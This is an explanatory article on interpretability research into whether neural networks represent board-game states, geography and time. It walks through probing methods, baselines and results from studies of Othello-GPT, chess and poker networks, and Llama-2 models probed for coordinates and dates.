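# How neural networks represent geography, truth and board-game state: what interpretability studies found

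## What it means for a network to represent something

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The best-known kind at present is the language model, which takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. Anyone who has the weights can look at them, but they are only numbers and give little idea of how the network arrives at an output. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Since 2022, a good part of its work has concerned three things that nobody taught the networks directly: where places are, whether a statement is true, and where the pieces are on a game board.

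Studies in this area usually claim that a network "represents" geography, truth or the state of a board game. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate state of a network a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science mean something stronger, that a representation explains the system's performance, in that the system would have failed at its task had it not represented the property. This stronger claim is more interesting but much harder to establish, and most disputes in the field are about how much of it a given experiment has shown.

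### How a transformer turns text into activations

Nearly all the networks in these studies are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in a network trained on a game, single moves. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table, then passes that list through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this process as repeated addition. Each layer takes weighted sums of the current list, computes something from them and adds the result to the list. The running total, which is the original table entry plus everything the layers have added so far, is called the residual stream.

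A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream, so the stream for "is" in "The capital of France is" can contain information about France. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the transformer compares the final list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of next token y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final list for the context, γ(y) is the stored list for y, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

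An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A network with 32 layers that processes a five-token sentence produces 160 activations, each with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. An individual entry need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space of activations, adjust the layers to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So researchers mostly look for directions in that space (particular weighted mixtures of the entries) and pay less attention to individual entries.

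A language model is trained to predict the next token in a passage. The training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this a very large number of times, and no part of the procedure refers to longitude, truth or the state of a board.

### Surface statistics, or a model of what produced the text

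A network might get good at predicting text by learning only which words tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the deflationary view. On this view, the network is in effect a huge tally of how often "The best pet is a" precedes "dog" or "cat", perhaps with some shallow rules of thumb. On the rival view, training produces an internal structure that stands for the situation behind the text, and the network uses that structure to make its predictions. Many authors call such a structure a world model, though they differ on how much the term requires.

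The training objective specifies what the network must predict but not how, so it doesn't show which of these views is right. The two views are also compatible. Beckmann and Queloz argue that memorised fragments, word statistics and more structured mechanisms can coexist in one network. If so, it makes sense to ask which of them handles a particular task.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, adds that people who argue about language models tend to confuse whether a model has grasped the language with whether it has thereby grasped the world. He begins with geometry, algebra and games, where it is fairly clear what system is being modelled. Geography, truth and board-game state are good cases to study for a similar reason. To check whether activations carry some fact, a researcher has to know it independently for thousands of examples.

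Board games meet this condition best. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps. A transcript lists only the squares played, and a disc may change colour several times after it is placed, but the rules fix the state of all 64 squares after every move. Places have coordinates that anyone can look up, and because these are quantities, a researcher can measure how far off an answer is. Truth is the most difficult of the three, because people agree about "Paris is in France" but agree much less about statements that are not so simple. People also tend to write true sentences more often than false ones, so a network could track how common a sentence is and appear to track truth.

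### Probes

The probe is the standard tool for comparing activations with known facts. To build one, a researcher runs many inputs through the trained network, records an activation for each, labels it with the known answer, and trains a second, far smaller model to predict the label from the activation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, liken the probe to a thermometer because it takes a measurement at some layer without changing the network.

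A linear probe does this with weighted sums. For a yes-or-no question, it computes a single score, w·h + b, where h is the activation and the probe's training sets the weights w and the offset b. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that activations had two entries and the question was whether a place lies north of the equator. If training set the weights to 1 and −1 and the offset to 0, the score would be the first entry minus the second.

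| Place | Role | Activation | North? | Score | Probability of "north" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | (3, 1) | yes | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | training | (5, 4) | yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| C | training | (1, 3) | no | −2 | 0.12 |
| D | training | (3, 5) | no | −2 | 0.12 |
| E | test | (6, 2) | yes | 4 | 0.98 |
| F | test | (4, 5) | no | −1 | 0.27 |

Neither entry is enough alone. The first is 3 for both A and D, which lie in different hemispheres, and no cut-off on the second separates A and B from C and D. The difference between the entries classifies all four correctly. Geometrically, the weights (1, −1) form an arrow, and the probe measures how far along that arrow an activation lies. Moving A from (3, 1) to (5, 3) changes both entries but leaves the score at 2. To predict latitude itself, researchers fit the weighted sum directly to the degrees, without converting it to a probability.

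The probe should be judged on rows E and F, because they weren't used to set its weights. If A, B and C were labelled by coin toss, some straight line would separate the yeses from the noes whatever the result, so a probe can score 100% on meaningless labels. The same is true of 4,097 items when activations have 4,096 entries, except for unlucky arrangements of the points. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many entries to work from can overfit in this way, and that its measurements would then be meaningless.

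Even a random split into training and test items can overstate what a probe has learned. If Lyon is in the training set and Marseille is in the test set, a probe that has learned only which cities are in France will still place Marseille fairly well. A stricter design holds out a whole block, such as a country or a topic, and tests only on that.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A more powerful probe would often score higher than a weighted sum, but it might do the computing itself. A large enough probe given only the list of Othello moves could learn to play the game out and report the board, and its success would not be evidence about the network under study. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on their materials. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*,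 reports a counterargument from Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation holds. That seems right if the goal is to measure the total. But a weak probe is better for finding out what information the network itself has put into a convenient form, and a weighted sum also resembles how each layer takes in the residual stream.

The preference for linear probes also rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks encode properties of their input as directions in activation space. The idea has roots in older work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which every property that a network uses has a linear direction,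 from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version looks false. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no single direction puts points on a circle in order. The weak version is consistent with almost any result, and Lee, Canby and colleagues object that it hardly counts as a hypothesis. They argue that a claim becomes testable only once someone names the model, the layer, the exact property and the dataset.

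Saying that a network represents a concept can mean several things. Park and colleagues distinguished three claims, which Lee and colleagues list: that the differences between contrasting pairs for a concept all lie in one shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector to the activation can change it. Park and colleagues showed how to unify the three with a suitable definition of angles and lengths, but their proof covers only the last layer, and much of the work on places, truth and board states concerns middle layers.

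*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes between a network storing properties linearly and a probe being able to read them linearly. For example, three properties can be stored in a plane as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If all three are on at once, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as when all are off, so a probe can't tell the two cases apart even though the storage is linear. If only one property is ever on at a time, a weighted sum easily identifies it. Real activations have room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other. The paper shows that the number of properties a network can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even when every property must be linearly readable.

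A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network does not represent a property. The network may encode the property nonlinearly, or the researcher may have defined it in a way that does not match how the network encodes it.

### What a successful probe leaves open

When a linear probe predicts a property well on items outside its training data, whether the network represents that property in the strong sense depends on four conditions. The information must be present in the activations, it must exceed what the input alone reveals, the network must use it, and errors in it must be able to cause errors in the output. Harding takes her three criteria, information, use and misrepresentation, from the philosophy of cognitive science. The comparison with the input comes from the technical literature on probing.

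To say that information is present in a network, Harding requires only a successful probe, one whose average error on unseen items falls below some threshold. This is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because the information may already be in the input. Alain and Bengio stress that no layer can add information about the input; each can only keep it or lose some. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the picture. Likewise, a list of Othello moves already determines the board, and a linear probe can show that the network has made the board easy to read.

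A place name alone can reveal a lot about its location, and the wording of a statement may hint at whether it is true. Researchers therefore need a text baseline, which measures how well one can predict the property without the network's own computation. Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8, which depends entirely on what it is compared with. Possible comparisons include always guessing the most common label, probing fixed word vectors, and probing a copy of the network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word an arbitrary label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. On part-of-speech tagging, they found that linear probes were more selective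 than multilayer ones with similar accuracy. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure only the information that an activation holds beyond the baseline.

The standard caution about every probing result is that a network may not use a property even if a probe can decode it. Researchers train the probe after the network and on a different task, so nothing guarantees that the network's later layers draw on what the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues built training data where a property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover that property from the trained network.

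To test whether a network uses information about a property, researchers change its activations during a run and measure the effect on the output. By Harding's standard, the change should remove the information about that property, leave other properties intact, and make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing grammatical number moves these towards 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output may be worse, but the model still strongly prefers the singular. Leaving other properties intact is difficult because properties are often correlated. An edit that erases latitude may well erase information about climate too. No experiment can check every other property, or every way in which later layers might use the one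 being tested, and Harding accepts that the evidence will be a matter of degree.

The disputed criterion is that a network must be able to misrepresent a property. To do so, it must have an activation that normally tracks the property but is wrong for a particular input, so a network with no information about the property cannot misrepresent it. Harding's example is a language model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it does so because it has coded "waltzes" as a verb, changing only that coding to "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, and also objects that tying representation to a single task loses generality. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion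 redundant for beliefs. Whichever definition is right, experimenters can test for misrepresentation by correcting a suspected error. For example, if a game-playing network makes an illegal move because its internal board has one disc the wrong colour, correcting that disc should make the illegal move less likely.

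## Probing for the board in networks trained on game moves

An Othello game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. A move is legal only if one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The move turns over these discs, sometimes along several lines at once. A player with no legal move must pass, and the game ends when neither player can move. Checking whether a move is legal therefore requires knowing the current colour of discs that may be several squares away.

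### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and then searched its activations for a representation of the board. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations of 512 entries. It has 25 million weights, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), far fewer than current language models. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are occupied from the start. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all.

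Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides played random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 games between strong human players. The random games contain no strategy, so they can teach only which moves are legal. On games outside its training data, the first copy's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the copy trained on human games and 93.29% for a network with random weights.

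There are far too many possible Othello games for a network of this size to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They trained another copy of the network on 20 million new games, none of which began with C5. Black has four possible opening moves, so this excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%. Li and colleagues point out that some of the test positions may have come up in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. However, the network received only moves, not positions. The test rules out a memorised list of games, but not a large collection of local rules of thumb, which would also carry over to a new opening.

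### The first probes for the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activation for the latest move. They tried linear probes and nonlinear probes with one hidden layer, which can combine entries of the activation in ways that a weighted sum can't. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Random weights | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
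|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

For comparison, Li and colleagues give the error rate for always answering "empty" as 47% in a footnote and 52.95% in the main text. The second figure seems correct, because over a 60-move game discs occupy on average about 34 of the 64 squares, so "empty" is wrong for 53% of squares and right for 47%.

A square is occupied if its token has appeared in the list of moves, and random weights don't destroy that information. This can explain why a probe on a network with random weights gets nearly three quarters of the squares right. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the 53% of squares that are occupied, or about 26% of all squares, which is close to the error rate for the untrained network. By the same arithmetic, which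 counts every error as a colour error, the linear probe on the best trained network still got the colour of nearly four discs in ten wrong, while the nonlinear probe got about three in a hundred wrong.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board and that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". To support the first claim, they edited the activations and checked which moves the network then predicted. Taken alone, the nonlinear probe's results are open to a common objection to powerful probes, raised for this study in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the probe may have computed the board itself. The same kind of probe did no better than chance at identifying a piece's colour in an untrained network, which partly answers the objection by showing that the probe can't work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. It could still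 have finished a computation that the trained network had only partly completed.

The nonlinear probes were also most accurate on squares that had last changed some moves earlier, and less accurate on those that had changed very recently or a long time ago. Li and colleagues interpreted this as a short period of uncertainty after each change, followed later by some forgetting.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

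Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Black moves first, so they labelled black discs "mine" at odd-numbered moves and "yours" at even-numbered ones. With these labels, a linear probe classified 90.9% of squares correctly at the earliest layer they tested and 99.6% at the best one. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0%, and nonlinear probes for those labels reached at most 98.7%.

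The two sets of labels differ only in one extra fact, namely whose turn it is.

| Whose disc | Whose turn | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| mine | black's | black |
| mine | white's | white |
| yours | black's | white |
| yours | white's | black |

A disc is black when the first two columns are "mine" and "black's" or when they are "yours" and "white's". Logicians call this kind of dependence an exclusive-or: changing either ingredient alone always changes the answer. No weighted sum can compute one. Let m be 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours", and let t be 1 when it is black's turn and 0 when it is white's. If the network stores m and t along two directions, then all that a linear probe can get from them is a score of the form a·m + b·t + c, with a, b and c free to choose. For the score to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones, four things must hold:

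- mine, black's turn: a + b + c > 0
- yours, white's turn: c > 0
- mine, white's turn: a + c < 0
- yours, black's turn: b + c < 0

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + 2c > 0. Adding the last two gives a + b + 2c < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of a, b and c works. A probe with a hidden layer can work, because one hidden unit can respond when m and t are both 1 and another when they are both 0.

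This explains Li and colleagues' results fairly well. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which the nonlinear probe could compute and the linear probe could not. The objection that a probe may do the computation itself was therefore partly right, but the nonlinear probe added only one small step at the end. The network had already done the hard part, tracking who owns each disc after every capture. The explanation applies only to a network that stores ownership and turn and nothing else about colour. If Othello-GPT had also stored "this disc is black" along a direction of its own, the original linear probes would have found it.

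Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that it is more useful for the network to store discs as "mine" and "yours" than as black and white. The rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. With colours, the network would need one version of the rule for odd moves and another for even ones.

The baselines in this second study are harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues found the most common state for each square and move number in 60,000 training games, and always guessing that state was right 61.8% of the time. They also report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a network with random weights. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' results, where such a probe was right on more than 70% of squares, and it is lower than the accuracy of always answering "empty". It is probably safer to compare the trained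 network's 99.6% with the 61.8% from guessing. Nanda and colleagues did have a cleaner test set, because they tested on 1,000 games that they had kept apart. Li and colleagues divided individual pairs of activations and squares at random, so positions from the same game could appear in both the training and test sets.

Linear probes could also read out which discs the latest move had flipped. Because most discs stay put on any given move, Nanda and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms. The score rose from about 75 out of 100 at the earliest layer to 97 in later layers. They hadn't expected this. A program could track the board by applying each move's flips to the previous board, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't make 60 such updates in sequence.

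### Smaller networks, other architectures and other rules

A result from one network might not hold for others, but other researchers have also trained Othello networks. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. The smallest, with one layer and one head, picked a legal move 94.9% of the time, and the larger ones did so 98.6% to 99.9% of the time.

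In Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right 90.8% of the time after the first layer and 99.5% after the sixth, nearly the same as Nanda and colleagues found. Accuracy at a given layer was about the same however many layers the network had, so one layer was enough for probes to read roughly nine squares in ten. This could mean that the board emerges very easily, or that 90% is not a demanding score. Baselines can show how much of that accuracy would come from the moves alone, without working out any flips. Hazineh and colleagues also found that the one-layer networks did not seem to use the board that the probes could read.

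Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven architectures, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven had error rates below 0.1% when predicting the next move and between 2.8% and 6.2% when producing two moves in a row. Pretraining on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the results worse.

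Yuan and Søgaard compared the networks with each other instead of training probes. They gave two networks the same partial game and recorded the final-layer activation of each. They then fitted a single linear map, essentially a rotation, from the first network's activations to the second's, and measured how closely the results lined up, with 100% for a perfect match. The similarity was between 69% and 93% when they fitted the map on activations from the same 1,000 games in both networks, and between 73% and 97% when they fitted it without using information about which activations corresponded. In the second version, they trained another network to tell the mapped activations from the real ones and adjusted the map until that network could no longer do so.

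Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided, but that seems doubtful. The networks they compared had each trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage the ones trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so what they had in common was not an accurate representation of the board. Two networks that predict the next move from the same games should also end up with somewhat similar final layers whether or not either one tracks the discs. A study of modified Othello games showed a year later that a freely chosen rotation can also produce a lot of similarity by itself.

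In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on several variants of the game. In one variant, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. A third keeps the normal rules but shuffles which token stands for which square. Linear probes that classified squares as mine, yours or empty could read the board in every variant, although less well in early layers and in networks trained on two variants at once.

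The shuffled variant is the most informative. In a network trained on both normal and shuffled Othello, the probe directions for the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After the best rotation, the similarity was 0.98. As a control, Chawla and colleagues rotated randomised probe directions onto each other in the same way and got 0.68. The shuffled game's score is well above that, so the arrangement of the 64 squares was largely the same in both games despite the different tokens. The 0.68 figure doesn't carry over directly to Yuan and Søgaard's comparison, but it shows why a similarity of 70% or 80% needs a control.

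### Chess

Li and colleagues took their approach from Toshniwal and colleagues, who had trained transformers on lists of chess moves. Those networks learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, which suggested that they were tracking the position. Their training data wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination, so e2e4 moves whatever stands on e2 to e4. To give a legal destination after "e2", a network needs information about which piece is there and what stands in its way. But this evidence comes from the network's output and does not show how the network represents the board internally.

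Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied linear probes to chess. He wanted to know whether a readable board emerges only from training on artificial data, because the results for Othello networks trained on human games had been poor. He guessed that those networks had seen too few games. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set. The input was each game in standard chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character at a time. The networks made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. Memorised games can't account for this, since in a sample of 100 games the networks played, every game had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn.

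A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possible states. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, against about 75% for networks with random weights. The probes were most accurate at the sixth of the smaller network's eight layers, but they did not reach similar accuracy in the larger network until its twelfth layer. Karvonen had instead expected the larger network to compute the board state as early as possible and use its remaining layers to choose a move.

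Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces "mine" and "yours", but his results can't confirm that the network represents them this way rather than by colour, because he trained separate probes for white's moves and for black's. On white's moves, "mine" and "white" are the same label, so the exclusive-or of colour and turn never arises. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) later trained single probes for absolute colour on their own chess networks and got accuracies they describe as comparable with his. This doesn't contradict the Othello result, because storing colour directly may be more useful in chess, where a piece keeps its colour for the whole game, than in Othello, where any disc outside the corners can change sides.

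Balogh and Jelasity also noticed that a probe can score well on the usual accuracy measure by getting the empty squares right, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty and more become empty as the game goes on. They recalculated accuracy over only the squares that held a piece or that the probe classified as holding one.

| Training games | All squares | Squares with pieces |
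|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| 10 million random games | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 16 million Lichess games | 97.0% | 91.8% |

This correction would lower Karvonen's figure less. Even if all of the 0.4% of squares that his best probe got wrong had pieces on them, and pieces filled only a third of the board, the probe would still be right on nearly 99% of occupied squares. Accurate probes don't show that a network uses the board state they decode, however, and Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that most of their networks did.

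Karvonen's human games also came with the players' Elo ratings, the standard numerical measure of chess strength. Information about skill should help a network predict the next move, because weak players make different moves from strong ones. When he trained a probe to estimate white's rating, it was off by 150 points on average. This is a modest result, because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on a network with random weights was off by only 215. He then tried an easier task, classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050, and the probe on the larger network was right 90.5% of the time. Probes on networks with random weights were right about 70% of the time, so a fair amount about skill can be recovered from a game without training the network, and considerably more can be recovered after training. Skill is a better match for properties like truth than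 the board is, because the network was given no ratings during training and the moves are only evidence of a player's strength, whereas they determine the board exactly.

All of these networks were trained on only one kind of game. A researcher can ask a language model trained on ordinary text for the position after a list of moves, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cooper that does this. In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, Modenbach (2026) probed two such models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-3.1, without training them further. He gave them the written record of a game, asked for the best move, and trained 737 linear probes for yes-or-no questions like "is there a knight of mine on f3?". A given piece is rarely on a given square, so a probe could do very well by always answering no. To prevent this, he generated many random games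 and selected positions so that yes and no were about equally common for every question.

The probes' accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 100% on Qwen, with a median of 96.6%, and from 76.0% to 98.9% on Mistral, with a median of 88.7%. Guessing would give 50% if the answers were balanced, but they can't have been perfectly balanced. The best Mistral probe had an F1 score of 0.875, which is only possible at that accuracy if the answer was nearly always no. The accuracies are good for models not trained to play chess, but they are harder to interpret than Karvonen's results. Modenbach wanted the probes as a tool for studying something else and reports no untrained network or text baseline for them. The written moves also contain a lot of information about the board, since "Nf3" means that a knight has just moved to f3.

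In an example from the same paper, Qwen's written summary of a position puts white bishops on both b2 and e5, although a single bishop had moved from b2 to e5. It also puts the white king on d1, although that king had never left e1. Modenbach doesn't report what the probes gave for this position, and they may well have been right about these squares at the layer where he trained them. Either way, the model's written description can be badly wrong even when the probes have high average accuracy.

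### Poker

The moves so far determine the whole position in Othello and chess, but not in poker, where each player holds cards that the others can't see. A network can at best assign probabilities to the possible hidden cards, and theorists call this set of probabilities a belief state. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, looked for signs of one in a network based on GPT-2. They trained it to fill in tokens removed from the records of more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and all players share up to five others.

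Kamel and colleagues began with the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, which the cards determine. A linear probe identified it about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. Straights and flushes were too rare in the data to test. The researchers compare the gap between the two probes with the one that Li and colleagues found for Othello. Some other way of labelling the hands might make the rank linearly readable, as "mine" and "yours" did for the Othello board. Or the nonlinear probe may be working out the rank from the cards, which is easy to do. Accuracy was already high at the earliest layer, where the network has done the least processing, and that makes the second explanation more plausible. Probing a network with random weights would help to decide between the two, but the main results don't include this test.

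For the uncertain part of the game, Kamel and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe to predict a player's chance of winning, which they had estimated by simulation. They removed the other players' private cards from the game record. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated estimates, so a straight-line fit would account for about a third of the variation (r² = 0.35). Again, the probe did best on the early layers and worse on the later ones. They suggest that the later layers keep only what the network needs for predicting tokens. Much of a player's chance of winning depends on their own cards and the shared cards, which are all in the text. Showing that the network had formed a belief about the hidden cards would require evidence that the probe's prediction changes when only the opponents' betting changes.

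## Probing language models for places and dates

Language models train on text that contains a lot of geography, mostly in passing. A writer may mention that Lyon is south of Paris, or only that someone took the train from one to the other. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether a model trained on such text forms something like a map, and they used the same method to look for dates.

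### Six lists of names

| Dataset | Names | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | Caspian Sea |
| United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | Fenway Park |
| New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Cleopatra |
| Artworks | 31,321 | release date, 1950 to 2020 | Stephen King's It |
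| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date, 2010 to 2020 | (from the *New York Times*) |

Gurnee and Tegmark took the world list from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and kept only places whose article had at least 5,000 views over three years. Because the articles all come from the English Wikipedia, English-speaking countries are overrepresented, and the list has far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country.

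Some of the names contain clues to the location. About a quarter of the world entries had a state or province attached. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state, but the state is still in the text. The US list also includes postal codes, whose first digit runs from 0 in the north-east to 9 on the west coast.

The researchers ran each name through a model and recorded the activation for its last token at every layer, because only the last token can draw on the whole name. They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and smaller Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights.

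### From activations to coordinates

For each layer, the activations form a matrix A with one row per name, and the known coordinates form a matrix Y with the same number of rows. Gurnee and Tegmark computed the probe's weights W by ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions AW. The second grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. With only one activation entry a and one coordinate y, the formula for the weight reduces to Σay / (Σa² + λ). For two places with entries 1 and 2 and coordinates 10 and 20, the weight is 50/5 = 10 when λ is 0, which fits both places exactly, and 50/10 = 5 when λ is 5. The second fit is worse on these two places, but smaller weights often predict new names better because they fit chance patterns in the training set less closely. An activation in Llama-2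 has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, so the weights can fit many such patterns. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out training names one at a time and predicting their coordinates from the rest.

The main measure, R², compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Suppose three places lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50 and the probe predicts 15, 30 and 45. Its squared errors add up to 50, and always guessing the average, 30, would give 800, so R² is 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

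An error of 500 km is much more serious on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, so Gurnee and Tegmark also measured proximity error. This is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction is. If a probe puts Lyon 300 km from its true position, and 71 out of 1,000 places are predicted to be closer than that to the real Lyon, the proximity error is 0.071. A random prediction scores 0.5 on average.

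### What the probes recovered

The table gives R² on names outside the probe's training data, at a layer 60% of the way through each network. The last column is for a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
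| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

These scores can make the map seem more precise than it is. The typical error, as a share of the coordinates' standard deviation, is the square root of 1 − R². For the 70B model, that is about 30% for the world, 37% for the United States and 80% for New York. The world probe therefore places most locations in roughly the right region, while the New York probe's typical error is only about a fifth smaller than if it put every building in the middle of the city.

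Part of the world score doesn't require a language model. Fixed word vectors reach 0.50 to 0.59 on the same data, according to *World Properties without World Models* (2026). In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) got 0.33 for New York from the spelling of the names alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The 70B model's 0.359 lies inside that interval, so the New York result is not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

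In every dataset, R² rose steadily through about the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, but the largest Pythia model did much worse than the smallest Llama-2 despite having nearly as many weights. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

The nonlinear probes gained at most 0.02 over the linear ones on any model and dataset, and they sometimes did worse, as on New York. A weighted sum therefore seems to recover latitude, longitude and year about as well as anything else can. In the first Othello study, by contrast, the nonlinear probe did far better, but this turned out to be because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels.

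Gurnee and Tegmark also found that putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place name made little or no difference to the scores, which suggests that the model computes a place's location whenever its name appears. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, the activation for a full stop after the last word worked better than the activation for the last word.

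### A map in the network or in the probe

The main worry that Gurnee and Tegmark raise about their own results is that the probe might have drawn the map. Suppose that the network has a separate feature for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could then predict latitude as

65 × (is in Norway) + 42 × (is in Italy) + 0 × (is in Kenya) + …

with one term for each country. It would put Bergen at 65 degrees north, when the true figure is 60, and Palermo at 42 instead of 38. The resulting map would look good and R² would be high. But nothing in the network would place Italy between Norway and Kenya. The probe would have learned the latitude of each country from the labels that the researchers gave it, and the network would only have grouped places by country.

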